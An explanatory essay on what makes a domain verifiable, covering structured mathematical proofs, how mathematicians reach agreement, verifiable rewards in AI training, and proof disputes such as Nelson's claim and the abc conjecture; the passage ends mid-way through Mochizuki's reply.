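# Domain verifiability: breaking work into steps that practitioners can check

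## What does it mean for a domain to be verifiable?

A verifiable domain is a field whose work people can split into steps small enough that competent practitioners agree on whether each step is correct. Mathematics is the main example, and philosophers of mathematics have used similar ideas to explain what makes a proof acceptable. Verifiability also matters in practice for artificial intelligence (AI), because developers train and test models against judgements of correctness, which a person or a program has to supply.

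Two students who disagree about whether (x + 3)² equals x² + 9 can settle the question in a minute. They can put x = 1 into both sides and get 16 and 10, or multiply out the bracket and find the missing 6x. Any two students who knew the rules would reach the same answer. It is harder to settle a disagreement between two company directors about whether to cut prices to win customers from a rival. Each can give reasons, which may be good, about how the rival will respond, how much customers care about price, and how long the cash will last. A third director with the same training could side with either. Even a year of sales figures may not settle it, since nobody will have seen what the other plan would have done.

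### Steps, practitioners, graders and checkers

A step is one move in an argument or a task, and a reader judges it only against its stated premises and the rules of the field. A step can therefore be correct even if its premise is false. If a student writes 2 + 2 = 5 and then adds 1 to each side to get 2 + 2 + 1 = 6, only the first line is a mistake, because the second follows from it.

Some researchers grade more strictly. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 AI-written solutions to olympiad-level problems and asked mathematical experts to mark all 1,860 steps. They counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake or derived from an earlier one, much as some competitions give full points only to a fully correct solution. This stricter rule changes the number of wrong steps but not which solutions are judged correct, because the first error is in the same place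 either way. Counting only the steps that contain a new mistake is more useful for settling a dispute, because it traces the fault to one line.

A practitioner is a person trained in the field who can judge a step without relying on its author. In *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009), the philosopher Kenny Easwaran explained why this independence matters. He called a proof transferable if a relevant expert will become convinced of its conclusion just by considering each of its steps. One of his main examples, the Miller–Rabin test for whether a large number is prime, lacks this property. The test runs a quick calculation on the large number using different smaller numbers. If the large number is prime, no smaller number will show it to be composite (divisible by something other than 1 and itself). If it is composite, at least three quarters of all smaller numbers will, so a composite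 number would pass ten random trials less than once in a million times.

That is very strong evidence, but mathematicians still don't accept it as a proof. Easwaran's explanation is that the reader has to know that the ten numbers really were random, and the written argument can't establish that. But if a trial shows that the number is composite, the calculation is itself a deductive proof that any reader can repeat. Easwaran was answering Don Fallis, who had argued that mathematicians have no good grounds for rejecting probabilistic evidence while they accept proofs that are long, incomplete or partly done by computer. Easwaran left open whether transferability is important enough that it should keep shaping mathematical practice, but he claimed that it is a social virtue, which a mathematician working in isolation would not need.

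Practitioners can agree on an argument even if some of them are not convinced, since people get tired and some lack the background to follow it. De Toffoli (2021), in *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics*, therefore asked whether people with the relevant training could grasp an argument's content and supposed correctness, a property she called shareability. She allowed for arguments that a community can grasp together but no single reader can, as with the classification of finite simple groups, whose proofs are so large that several people have to divide the checking. She also distinguished agreement from truth, since experts sometimes mistake a faulty argument for a proof.

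Dividing the checking in this way depends on decomposition, the splitting of a claim or task into smaller parts that together establish or complete it. Getting most of the parts right is not enough. In the collection that Pandit and colleagues assembled, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but produced only 4 entirely correct solutions out of 72.

A grader is a person or an AI model that judges whether work is correct. A checker is a conventional program that applies fixed rules to accept or reject a formal proof, which is a proof written in an exact, computer-readable language using software called a proof assistant. If one mathematician gets the next step in another's formal proof wrong, the software reports an error. Asterisk's *Automating Math* points out that the two therefore do not have to trust each other or even fully understand each other's work.

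### Three properties that share a name

People call work verifiable when they can compare its final answer with a known one, when practitioners can check each step, or when a program can check each step. These properties often occur together in mathematics, which makes them easy to confuse.

The answer an election forecast gives can be checked even though the steps behind it cannot. After the vote, anyone can compare the predicted winner with the actual one. But experienced analysts disagree about whether a late scandal will sway voters in a given district, and a correct prediction does not show that the analyst weighed the scandal correctly.

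People can judge the steps of a written olympiad proof, but no automated checker can process them as written. In July 2025 an experimental model from OpenAI produced such proofs for five of the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. The team deliberately used ordinary mathematical prose instead of the proof assistant Lean. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview with the three researchers, Alexander Wei said that OpenAI hired former olympiad medallists, and that three of them graded each proof and reached a unanimous verdict every time. The sample is small, OpenAI chose the graders itself, and Wei's account leaves open whether they agreed before they conferred. The marking still illustrates the kind of judgement involved, in which trained readers assess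 an argument without a program to check it.

A program can check each step of a formal proof without an answer key, so it can accept a proof of a theorem that nobody had proved before. People cannot always check the steps that a program can. Easwaran notes that, since Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published their proof of the four-colour theorem in 1976, mathematicians have accepted proofs in which only a computer can carry out some of the steps.

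### What AI researchers usually mean by the word

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt a task many times and giving each attempt a score, called the reward. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. The method has no measure of correctness other than the score, so what the model learns depends heavily on where the score comes from.

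A mathematics question with a numerical answer can be checked with an answer key and a short program. Pandit and colleagues write that "verifiable" in AI training ordinarily means that a program can compare the solution with a known answer, either by matching the text or by using algebra to check that two expressions are equal. This approach to training is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described it as the major new training stage of 2025 in his review of that year (quoted in Willison, 2025).

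Even comparing answers takes some care. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it "simple but brittle", because a model may solve a problem correctly but write the answer in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 when the answer key has 1/2. Developers work around this with programs that extract and simplify the answer before comparing it. The textbook accepts an imperfect reward if it is reliable enough that pursuing it improves performance on the real task. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) identified two limits that better matching cannot remove. A model can reach the right answer through faulty logic or errors that happen to cancel, and a problem that asks for a proof may have no final answer to match.

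Someone also has to write an answer key beforehand. In *Rethinking Verifiability*, Kim separates problems that come with a test, such as a programming task with test cases, from problems that a program can score only with privileged information, such as a competition question with a hidden answer. The difference matters after training, because a program can still check a model's work on a new programming task that comes with test cases, but nobody has the answer key to an unsolved problem.

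Karpathy gave the best-known general definition in *Verifiability* (November 2025). He called a task verifiable to the extent that an AI can practise it. The practice environment must be resettable, so that the AI can start a new attempt; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, which means that "some automated process" can score any attempt. Karpathy argued that in the 1980s the best guide to which jobs computers would take over was whether someone could write down the procedure, as with typing and bookkeeping, while the best guide to what neural networks will do well is whether someone can score the result. He expected rapid progress in mathematics and code, and slower progress in creative and strategic work such as the directors' pricing decision.

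Another AI researcher, Jason Wei, put forward a similar claim in 2025 under the name "verifier's law". In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* he started from the observation that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a while to solve and moments to check. Some tasks run the other way: a person can propose an unusual diet in one sentence, and finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. The law holds that the ease of training an AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". Wei broke verifiability into five conditions:

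- everyone agrees what good solutions are;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
- the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely;
- the check can rank solutions by how good they are, beyond sorting them into right and wrong.

He added that people can make a task easier to check by preparing materials in advance, such as an answer key or a thorough set of test cases.

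"Law" overstates Wei's claim, because he didn't measure any proportion. His main evidence is that most benchmarks proposed for AI are easy to check and that AI has solved them. But he also remarked that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. This weakens his evidence, because a field that mostly builds and adopts easily checked tests will mostly see progress on those tests. The five conditions are still a useful description of what makes reinforcement learning convenient.

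A domain is verifiable when its practitioners agree about the steps in their work. Wei's first condition also involves agreement, but about whole solutions, and the rest of his list, like Karpathy's, concerns how quickly and easily a process can score them. Agreement about steps and easy automatic scoring can each occur without the other. One of Wei's examples is adding two 900-digit numbers. Checking the sum by hand takes about as much work as doing it, so the task has no helpful asymmetry, yet every column is a step on which anyone who can add will agree. Karpathy's list of verifiable tasks includes increasing the time that people spend watching videos. A computer can easily measure viewing time exactly, but no body of practitioners could go through the choice of videos and agree that each was correct.

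OpenAI's accounts of its olympiad result use both senses. Alexander Wei's announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, described the proofs as "hard-to-verify" and presented them as progress beyond training on "clear-cut, verifiable rewards". In an interview for Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), he called mathematics a good proving ground because people agree more easily on whether a proof is correct than they do on, say, poetry. These statements can both be true, because the proofs were hard to score automatically but were the sort of work that trained readers agree on.

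### Who supplies the judgement

Where no answer key or test exists, a developer can ask practitioners to check the work, but their time is expensive. The marking for *Hard2Verify* took more than 500 hours, including reviews, or about 16 minutes per step. Reinforcement learning generates far more attempts than people could read at that pace, and Pandit and colleagues conclude that training on open-ended problems needs automatic graders, which in practice means other AI models.

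A model's skill at checking work is separate from the nature of the field, but the field determines whether anyone can measure that skill. Developers test a grader by comparing its verdicts with verdicts they can already trust, which practitioners can provide in mathematics. Practitioners often cannot provide them when the work is keeping large computer systems running while people use them, as Beckett (2026) describes in *The Verifiability Gap in Production Engineering*. The same change to a system may be right during normal operation and catastrophic during a partial outage. The engineers on call are best placed to judge it, but their own picture of the system is incomplete, so their labels are "expert judgements under uncertainty". When a model's verdict differs from such a label, the developer cannot tell whether the model or the engineer was mistaken.

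## How is a mathematical argument broken into steps that people agree on?

Mathematicians break an argument into steps by adding detail wherever a reader cannot see why a line follows from the lines before it. The proof that the square root of 2 is irrational is short enough to show the whole process. Irrational here means that no fraction of two whole numbers has a square of exactly 2. The proof below follows the outline in Leslie Lamport's *How to Write a Proof* (1993).

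Suppose that some rational number r has a square of 2.

1. Write r as m/n, where m and n are whole numbers with no common factor greater than 1.
2. Then m is even.
3. Then n is even too.
4. So m and n have the common factor 2, which contradicts line 1. No such r exists.

A mathematician would accept this after a moment's thought. A student might object to line 2, because nothing so far explains why m has to be even. The author can answer by giving line 2 a proof of its own:

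- 2.1. m² = 2n², because (m/n)² = 2 and multiplying both sides by n² gives this equation.
- 2.2. m² is even, because it is twice a whole number.
- 2.3. m is even, because any whole number with an even square is itself even.

School algebra is enough to check 2.1 and 2.2, but the student may now object to 2.3. It works for 4, 16 and 36, whose square roots are 2, 4 and 6, but three examples cannot show that it works for every whole number. The author expands that line as well:

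- 2.3.1. Suppose m were odd. Then m = 2k + 1 for some whole number k.
- 2.3.2. Then m² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, which is odd.
- 2.3.3. That contradicts 2.2, so m is even.

Anyone who can multiply out a bracket can check 2.3.2. Line 3 follows from the reasoning in 2.3. Since m is even, it equals 2p for some whole number p, so 4p² = 2n². Then n² = 2p² is even, so n is even. A reader could also ask why the fraction in line 1 can always be in lowest terms. Lamport answers by starting with any fraction equal to r and dividing the top and bottom by their greatest common divisor. If some number s greater than 1 still divided both results, then s times the greatest common divisor would divide the original top and bottom, which is impossible because no common divisor can be larger than the greatest one.

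### Lamport's structured proofs

Lamport proposed that mathematicians write all their proofs in a layered form. Every assertion has a number and its own short proof, which lists the earlier facts it uses. Each proof ends with a line marked Q.E.D., where the author has to show that the preceding lines establish the goal. Readers can read only the top level for an outline, or go down as many levels as they need to settle a doubt. In ordinary prose, each added detail makes the main argument harder to follow.

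Numbering the facts also makes small mistakes easy to find. For example, Lamport's own 1993 proof justifies m² = 2n² by citing the fact that m and n have no common factor, when the calculation needs the fact that r = m/n. A reader who looks up the reference can see the mistake and correct it in seconds.

Lamport (2011), in *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, suggested finding missing detail by imagining a curious child who asks "Why?" after every assertion. He tried this on a four-sentence proof, from Michael Spivak's textbook *Calculus*, that a function is increasing wherever its slope is positive. The proof relies on the Mean Value Theorem, by which the slope somewhere between two points on a smooth curve equals the average slope between them. The child would ask why the theorem applies, since it requires the function to be continuous (to have no jumps). The function is continuous by another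 theorem, 36 pages earlier in the book, which neither Spivak's proof nor Lamport's first rewriting mentioned. Lamport replaced the single line with three: the function has a slope everywhere between the two points, so it is continuous there, so the Mean Value Theorem applies.

The exercise also exposed a larger omission. Spivak had shown that the function is higher at the second of two points than at the first, but had never explained why this proves that the function is increasing. A mathematician fills in that step without noticing, but a first-year student may not. In Lamport's format, the author has to write it down because the last line must reach the stated goal.

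The child's questions have to stop somewhere. When the aim is to convince other people, the author can stop once no competent reader asks for more, and Lamport accepts that this point comes sooner for a mathematician than for a beginner. He set a stricter rule for authors checking their own work, which is to keep expanding the proof until the lowest-level statements are obvious and then expand those once more. He argued that authors are likely to miss a gap that a sceptic would notice, because they already believe the theorem. With enough levels, a proof would reach elementary axioms, which mathematicians assume without proof, but ordinary proofs stop long before that.

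Lamport's evidence for the method is his own experience, as he recalls it. In the early 1970s he expanded a half-page proof from John Kelley's topology textbook for a class, and after five pages he realised that it was wrong. Some twenty years later he reread the same proof several times and could find nothing wrong with it. When he began rewriting it in structured form, he found the error within minutes. He and Martín Abadi later restructured the proofs for a joint paper and found serious mistakes in almost every one, although the theorems were correct. In their next project, they discovered that some of their conjectures were false when they tried to write structured proofs. None of these cases compared the format with an equally careful rereading of prose, though the Kelley case comes closest.

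### Why correct steps make a correct whole

Line 2.1 depends on two premises, r = m/n and r² = 2. A reader can check that it follows from them without knowing whether r exists, how the author will use m², or whether line 3 contains a mistake. If every line passes, the conclusion follows from the original assumptions, because line 1 follows from them and each later line follows from lines already established. Several people can divide the checking, since whoever checks line 3 can take line 2 as given.

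The method works only if readers also check how the steps fit together. A proof can go wrong by using a result outside the assumption it depends on. Line 2.3.2 shows that m² is odd, but only under the assumption that m is odd. If line 3 used the same statement, the proof would fail even though the algebra in 2.3.2 is right. Lamport's numbering guards against this error because an author may use a substep only inside the proof of the step it belongs to. Prose proofs often leave it unclear where an assumption stops applying.

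Another danger is that the parts do not cover the whole claim. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published an argument for the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood pointed out that Kempe had not considered some of the possible configurations (De Toffoli and Fontanari, 2023, *Recalcitrant Disagreement in Mathematics*). A reader who checked only the cases Kempe discussed could have missed the problem. The claim that a list of cases is complete therefore has to be a step too, and in Lamport's format it belongs in the final Q.E.D. line.

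### How errors accumulate

A long argument can easily fail even when each step is very likely to be right. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of being right, and a mistake in one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. The chance that all 100 steps are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

Now suppose that someone checks every step, catches 95% of the errors and never rejects a correct step. Out of 10,000 steps, about 100 will be wrong. The checker will catch about 95 of those and miss 5, so only about one in 2,000 of the steps that pass will be wrong. An argument whose 100 steps have all passed is then entirely right about 95% of the time. Reaching this rate requires sending work back, since only about 38% of the arguments get through on the first attempt.

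A second check that catches 95% of the remaining errors raises the figure to about 99.7%, but only if it misses errors independently of the first. A checker who misses exactly the same errors as the first would pass the same 5 wrong steps. Most pairs of checkers probably fall in between. The table includes a second checker who catches half of what the first missed, and shows how much worse the results are for an argument ten times as long.

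| Checks that every step has passed | Whole argument right, 100 steps | Whole argument right, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| One check that catches 95% of errors | 95% | 60% |
| A second check with the same blind spots | 95% | 60% |
| A second check that catches half of what the first missed | 97.5% | 78% |
| A second, independent check that catches 95% | 99.7% | 97.5% |

The percentages come from assumed error rates, and real errors are unlikely to be independent, because they tend to cluster in the difficult parts of a proof, where checkers also struggle. But mathematicians and philosophers have long recognised the pattern. In *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos quote David Hume's 1739 observation that a mathematician's confidence in a proof grows each time he goes over it, and grows more when his friends approve it. The table suggests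 that friends would help more because an author who rereads his own proof tends to miss many of the errors he missed the first time.

### How often published proofs are wrong

Journals rarely check proofs as thoroughly as this arithmetic implies they should. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2023) draws on 95 interviews, 87 of them with editors of mathematics journals. Editors usually ask for only one referee's report on whether a paper is correct, because checking typically takes eight to ten hours and sometimes several weeks. Many interviewees said they closely study the few places where the argument is new or surprising and skip the parts they believe they could fill in themselves, rather than reading line by line.

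Mathematicians who do stop at a doubtful step often check it without fully proving it. In an earlier study by Weber, eight mathematicians read several short arguments and were unsure about a particular assertion on 77 occasions. They wrote out a proof on 15 of those occasions, only sketched how a proof might go on 33, and tried specific examples, usually just a few, on 19. When Mejia-Ramos and Weber later surveyed 54 mathematicians with refereeing experience, 43% agreed that they commonly relied on well-chosen examples to accept a doubtful statement and read on, while 28% disagreed.

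Some errors reach print, but the best-known estimates of how many are little more than guesses. Lamport wrote in 1993 that as many as a third of published mathematics papers might contain mistakes, including false theorems, but he called the evidence anecdotal. Weber and colleagues cite Philip Davis's estimate that half of published proofs contain errors. Greiffenhagen quotes the original 1972 remark, in which Davis repeated what a former editor of *Mathematical Reviews* had told him "somewhat in jest".

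Counts of published mathematical errors do not give an error rate. In 1935 Maurice Lecat listed 500 errors by 330 mathematicians, but he did not establish how many correct results had been published. Joseph Grcar compared the corrections published by journals in different fields and found that mathematics papers were not significantly less likely to need one. His comparison includes only errors that somebody noticed and a journal corrected, and fields differ in how hard readers look for mistakes and how willing authors are to admit them.

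A faulty proof may still have a true conclusion, as Lamport and Abadi found. Michael Aschbacher, who worked on the classification of finite simple groups, judged that a full proof would run to more than 10,000 pages and would certainly contain undetected errors, but he still considered the theorem proved. The arithmetic above gives the chance that every line is right, but mathematicians often care more about whether someone could repair the wrong lines. Greiffenhagen's interviewees expected the community to eventually find the mistakes in important papers because other people would use the results, but they had less to say about papers that nobody uses.

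### Testing whether mathematicians agree

Readers can agree that an argument is valid because they have all missed the same error. Researchers have also tested agreement directly, by giving many mathematicians the same argument and comparing their verdicts. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) gave 109 research-active mathematicians a short argument for the standard calculus result that the integral of 1/x is the natural logarithm of x plus a constant. They told them that someone had submitted the argument to *The Mathematical Gazette*, a journal of expository mathematics, and asked whether it was valid.

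The argument that Inglis and colleagues used swapped the order of a limit and an integral without explaining why this was allowed. The swap was valid in that argument, but it can fail in others. For example, a rectangle with base 1/n and height n, standing at the left end of the line from 0 to 1, always has area 1. For any point to the right of 0, the rectangle eventually becomes too narrow to cover it as n grows, so the height above that point drops to 0. Taking the area before the limit therefore gives 1, while taking the limit first gives 0.

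Twenty-nine of the mathematicians (27%) called the argument valid and 80 (73%) called it invalid. Half of the applied mathematicians accepted it, compared with 17% of the pure mathematicians. The researchers then told everyone that another mathematician had criticised the swap, in case those who accepted the argument had overlooked it. More than 80% thought the criticism reasonable, but 24 of the 29 who had accepted the argument said the criticism was not enough to make the argument invalid.

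Inglis and colleagues concluded that contemporary mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity. The follow-up answers suggest a narrower disagreement. Most participants on both sides could see that the author had left out a justification, but they disagreed about whether that was acceptable. An extra line showing that the swap is safe in this case would probably have satisfied most of the objectors, although the researchers did not test that. The result matters for anyone who needs a yes-or-no verdict on a finished proof, because two competent referees can understand the argument equally well and still disagree about whether it is valid.

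Smaller studies had already produced similar splits. In two of them, a total of 20 mathematicians judged two short arguments from elementary number theory. Two former research mathematicians had selected the first as clearly valid and the second as invalid. Only 14 of the 20 accepted the first, and only 12 rejected the second.

In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof* (2019), Weber and Czocher asked 94 mathematicians whether five arguments qualified as proofs. They largely agreed that the typical arguments, which used standard methods of inference, were valid. They disagreed about one that relied on a picture and another that relied on a computer. The mathematicians regarded those two as unusual and knew that many colleagues might judge them differently.

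Weber worked on both studies, and their results seem to conflict but can be reconciled. Mathematicians agree when the inferences are standard and the author has written them out. They agree less when the author leaves a large gap or uses a kind of inference that the profession has not agreed to accept. This roughly fits the definition of a verifiable domain, which requires agreement only about sufficiently small steps. The support is indirect, though, because the researchers in both studies asked for verdicts on whole arguments. In a more direct test, several mathematicians would judge each step separately, and researchers would then expand the steps on which the mathematicians disagreed to see whether their verdicts converged.

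### Why they agree

Mathematicians are very good at agreeing on whether a proof establishes its theorem. One explanation, which the philosopher Jody Azzouni proposed in 2004, is that every good informal proof indicates a derivation, a list of formulas in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. People can check a derivation without understanding the symbols, so there is little room to disagree about it. On this view, readers of the same informal proof agree because they are responding to the same derivation. Derivations do exist for simple theorems. For example, Freek Wiedijk collected proofs of the irrationality of √2 written for seventeen different proof systems.

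Clarke-Doane, in *Proof and Agreement in Mathematics*, gives an argument for this kind of view. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that, if the standard axioms are consistent, no derivation from them can settle the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. Mathematicians concluded that looking for an ordinary proof from those axioms was a waste of time. They would have had no reason to conclude this unless they thought that an ordinary proof requires a derivation. But Clarke-Doane also warns that it is hard to say what "indicates" means, and the calculus study shows why. A derivation of the result exists, but the mathematicians in that study were in effect divided over whether an argument with that gap had done enough to indicate it.

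Wagner (2022), in *Mathematical consensus*, objects that this approach explains actual consensus by formalization, even though mathematicians almost never write their proofs in a formal language. He describes agreement as the outcome of negotiation. Greiffenhagen's interviews illustrate this. Referees seldom find a plain mistake, but they often meet a passage they cannot follow and ask the author to explain it. The author usually fills the gap, but occasionally withdraws the paper. Wagner adds that a successful negotiation can still leave disagreement over whether the repaired proof is really the same as the original. If it is not, the original may never have been valid.

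Wagner also points out that consensus about the validity of arguments was weaker, or understood differently, in earlier European mathematics and in other mathematical cultures. It rose sharply around the beginning of the twentieth century, when mathematicians were developing formal systems. He therefore thinks that formalisation contributed to modern consensus, but not because people wrote out formal proofs. Lamport's method suggests one way it could have contributed. If author and reader agree that the reader can ask for any step to be expanded, and both know what a complete expansion would look like, an author who cannot supply the next level of detail has to concede the point.

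The number theorist Andrew Granville puts more weight on the community. In *Accepted proofs* (2023), he asks whether a reviewer can ever verify a proof objectively, without relying on experience and prejudice. In the Quanta Magazine interview *Why Mathematical Proof Is a Social Compact*, he said that the main purpose of a proof is to persuade its reader. He thinks the best verification mathematicians have is for many people to examine a proof from different perspectives and find that it fits with what they already know. He described acceptance as a kind of compact between author and community. He thought Shinichi Mochizuki had broken it by declining to make his claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a problem in number theory, accessible to others.

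Granville's account explains the gap between pure and applied mathematicians well, since the two communities train people to expect different amounts of detail. It explains less well why mathematicians agree more than most other scholars do, because philosophers and literary critics also have communities with shared standards and still disagree. Azzouni can explain this difference between fields, because only mathematical arguments have derivations behind them, but he has more trouble explaining the split among mathematicians. Wagner explains both best. In his account, people negotiate over how much an author has to write down, while the rules of inference limit what either side can accept as an answer.

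### Valid proofs and true axioms

Mathematicians can agree that a proof is valid without agreeing that its conclusion is true. De Toffoli and Fontanari explain that a proof justifies only the claim that a proposition is true if the axioms are. Axioms need some other defence, and mathematicians and philosophers have disagreed about them for more than a century. Most mathematicians work from a list of axioms called ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice). If ZFC is consistent, a mathematician can add either the continuum hypothesis or its negation without creating a contradiction. Proofs from the two enlarged lists could then reach opposite conclusions, and a referee could correctly accept both.

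According to Granville, research mathematicians have little difficulty with differences over axioms. They state which axioms they are using and carry on. Such differences are also compatible with the definition of a verifiable domain, though verifiability cannot settle a disagreement about premises.

Clarke-Doane doubts that even the conditional claim, that a theorem follows from certain axioms, is as secure as it looks. When mathematicians accept Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many prime numbers, he asks whether they agree that it is true, that it follows from the usual axioms of arithmetic, or that it follows from those axioms by the rules of classical logic. The last claim is the most cautious and the most likely to win agreement. But checking whether something follows within a logic also takes reasoning, and people who reason by different logics can reach different verdicts.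 His examples come from unusual systems, including one in which some contradictions are true, and he does not suggest that working mathematicians often disagree in this way. He thinks the rarity of such disagreements needs explaining, and that proof alone cannot explain it, because two people have to share some rules of reasoning before either can check a proof for the other.

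## Why can disputes about a proof usually be resolved, and when can they not?

Two mathematicians who disagree about a proof can usually settle it by finding the step on which they differ. Suppose an author claims a theorem and a critic rejects the proof. The author lists ten sub-claims that together establish the theorem. If the critic agrees that the ten would be enough, she must doubt at least one of them, or she would have to accept the theorem. She picks one, the author splits it into ten smaller sub-claims, and they repeat this until they reach a step too small to split. Someone trained in the field then judges that step.

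The student who objected to the proof about √2 took this route, from line 2 to line 2.3 and then to the algebra underneath it. Much longer proofs need only a few more rounds. If every claim splits into ten, each round cuts the number of steps in dispute by a factor of ten, so a proof with a million smallest steps takes six rounds and one with a billion takes nine. In six rounds, the critic looks at 60 sub-claims and the judge rules on one step. Checking all million steps at 16 minutes each, the pace of the experts who marked *Hard2Verify*, would take one person more than 130 years of full-time work.

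This saving depends on the critic choosing a false sub-claim. If she picks a true one, the dispute will narrow to a part of the proof that contains no mistake, and the judge will rule against her even if there is a mistake elsewhere. A ruling for the author therefore answers only one objection and leaves the rest of the proof unchecked. If the judge rules for the critic, the proof fails as written, though the author may be able to repair it.

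The procedure has three requirements:

- both sides agree on what follows from what, so that at each level they accept that the sub-claims would establish the claim above them;
- the author is willing to expand any step that the critic picks;
- the judge is competent to say whether a step at the bottom is correct.

If the critic doubts that the list of sub-claims is complete, as Heawood did with Kempe's cases, the two sides can treat its completeness as another sub-claim and break that into smaller steps. The dispute is harder to resolve if they cannot agree on what a sub-claim means, because each side will expand it differently.

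### Nelson's claim that arithmetic is inconsistent

In September 2011 Edward Nelson, a mathematician at Princeton, announced that he was writing up a proof that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Peano arithmetic is the standard list of axioms for the whole numbers. If the axioms were inconsistent, one could derive a contradiction from them, such as 0 = 1. The blog post *radical predicativism* (2011) reproduced his announcement, which also claimed that a small part of a much weaker system is inconsistent. The post's author expected someone to find a flaw.

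Baez (2011) opened a discussion of Nelson's claim on 27 September in *The Inconsistency of Arithmetic*. That afternoon, Steinert-Threlkeld (2011) pointed readers of a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics to an objection that Terence Tao had posted under Baez's article. Tao thought the outline too sketchy to count as a full proof, but he could reconstruct enough of it to see where it would go wrong. Daniel Tausk independently found an error and wrote to Nelson privately. Nelson defended his argument at first, but on 1 October he replied to Tao that his original response had been wrong and that he withdrew the claim (comment quoted in Digitopoly, *Online science and the speed of review*, 2011).

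The faulty step concerned a search program that the logician Gregory Chaitin devised. The program goes through every possible proof from a list of axioms until it finds one showing that some number is too complicated for any program shorter than a limit ℓ to print. It then prints that number. If the search program is shorter than ℓ, it has printed a number that, according to the proof, no program that short can print. Consistent axioms therefore cannot yield such a proof if ℓ is large enough to exceed the length of the search program, including its description of the axioms.

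Nelson wanted to derive a contradiction of this kind within arithmetic while limiting the complexity of the proofs. In *inconsistency of P* (2011), the message announcing his withdrawal, he explained that a suitable proof of low complexity existed under one of the assumptions in his outline, but the program might instead find a shorter proof of high complexity, "with no control over how high". Tao had approached the problem through the axioms, whose description would become more complicated as the argument moved through its levels, so its complexity would not stay below ℓ.

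Nelson, Tao and Tausk resolved their dispute quickly because they accepted the same rules of inference and the outline was short. Tao also supplied much of the missing detail, which a critic does not have to do. Raatikainen (2011) replied on the mailing list that he doubted Tao and Tausk had found the true flaw, because several of their statements about Chaitin's theorem seemed plainly false to him. He was unsure, though, that he had followed all of Nelson's argument. The dispute ended because Nelson conceded, even though not everyone agreed on what his mistake was.

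Nelson did not change his mind about arithmetic. His message ended by calling its consistency an open problem, which *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (Chow, 2018) notes many mathematicians may find bewildering. The exchange had settled whether one argument worked, but Nelson's doubts about the axioms predated that argument and went beyond it.

### The abc conjecture

The abc conjecture concerns whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. The conjecture is that c is rarely much larger than the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. The example 3 + 125 = 128 is unusual because those primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is only 30. More exactly, the conjecture is that for any exponent greater than 1, only finitely many examples have a c larger than the product raised to that exponent.

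In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University released four papers that claimed to prove the abc conjecture with a new theory, inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). The papers were long, introduced many new terms and relied on his earlier work. For years critics could not even begin to break the proof into smaller steps they could check. In Slashdot's *Titans of Mathematics Clash Over Epic Proof of ABC Conjecture*, the number theorist Frank Calegari explains that mathematicians were reluctant to say the proof had a problem because they could not point to a definite error.

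That changed after March 2018, when Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. In *Why abc is still a conjecture*, Scholze and Stix concluded that there was no proof. They placed the problem at Corollary 3.12 of the third paper, which Mochizuki derives from Theorem 3.11.

The best neutral account of this step comes from Project LANA (2026), an international group that is trying to check the theory with the proof assistant Lean. The overall strategy is to bound a quantity d attached to an elliptic curve (a curve defined by a certain type of cubic equation). If N × d is at most d + C, where N is at least 2 and C is fairly small, then subtracting d from both sides and dividing by N − 1 gives d ≤ C/(N − 1). A bound like this would imply the abc conjecture.

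The hard part is showing that N × d and d are nearly equal, even though one is normally N times the other. Mochizuki sets up two copies of the usual number-theoretic setting and links them so that an object of size N × d in one corresponds to an object of size d in the other. The link preserves only part of the arithmetic. Theorem 3.11 provides an algorithm that uses the surviving information to produce a range of possible results, with some deliberate looseness. Corollary 3.12 is the claim that the size of the original object is within the bound given by this range.

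Scholze and Stix objected to how the sizes are compared. Each copy has its own number line for measuring sizes, so comparing them requires a consistent way to match the lines. They drew a diagram with two routes between the lines. One route leaves lengths unchanged, and the other multiplies them by the average of 1², 2², and so on up to n², where n grows with a prime number ℓ used in the construction. If n is 5, the average is already 11. The two routes therefore give different lengths, and allowing for the difference introduces a factor of about ℓ², which would make the inequality far too weak to prove the abc conjecture. In their opinion, "small modifications will not rescue the proof strategy".

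Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had simplified his theory by treating objects as identical when the theory requires them to be distinct. He accepted that a mismatch of this kind appears whenever someone works inside a single copy of the arithmetic. But he said his proof calculates the size of one object in two equivalent ways, rather than comparing objects across the link as their diagram does.

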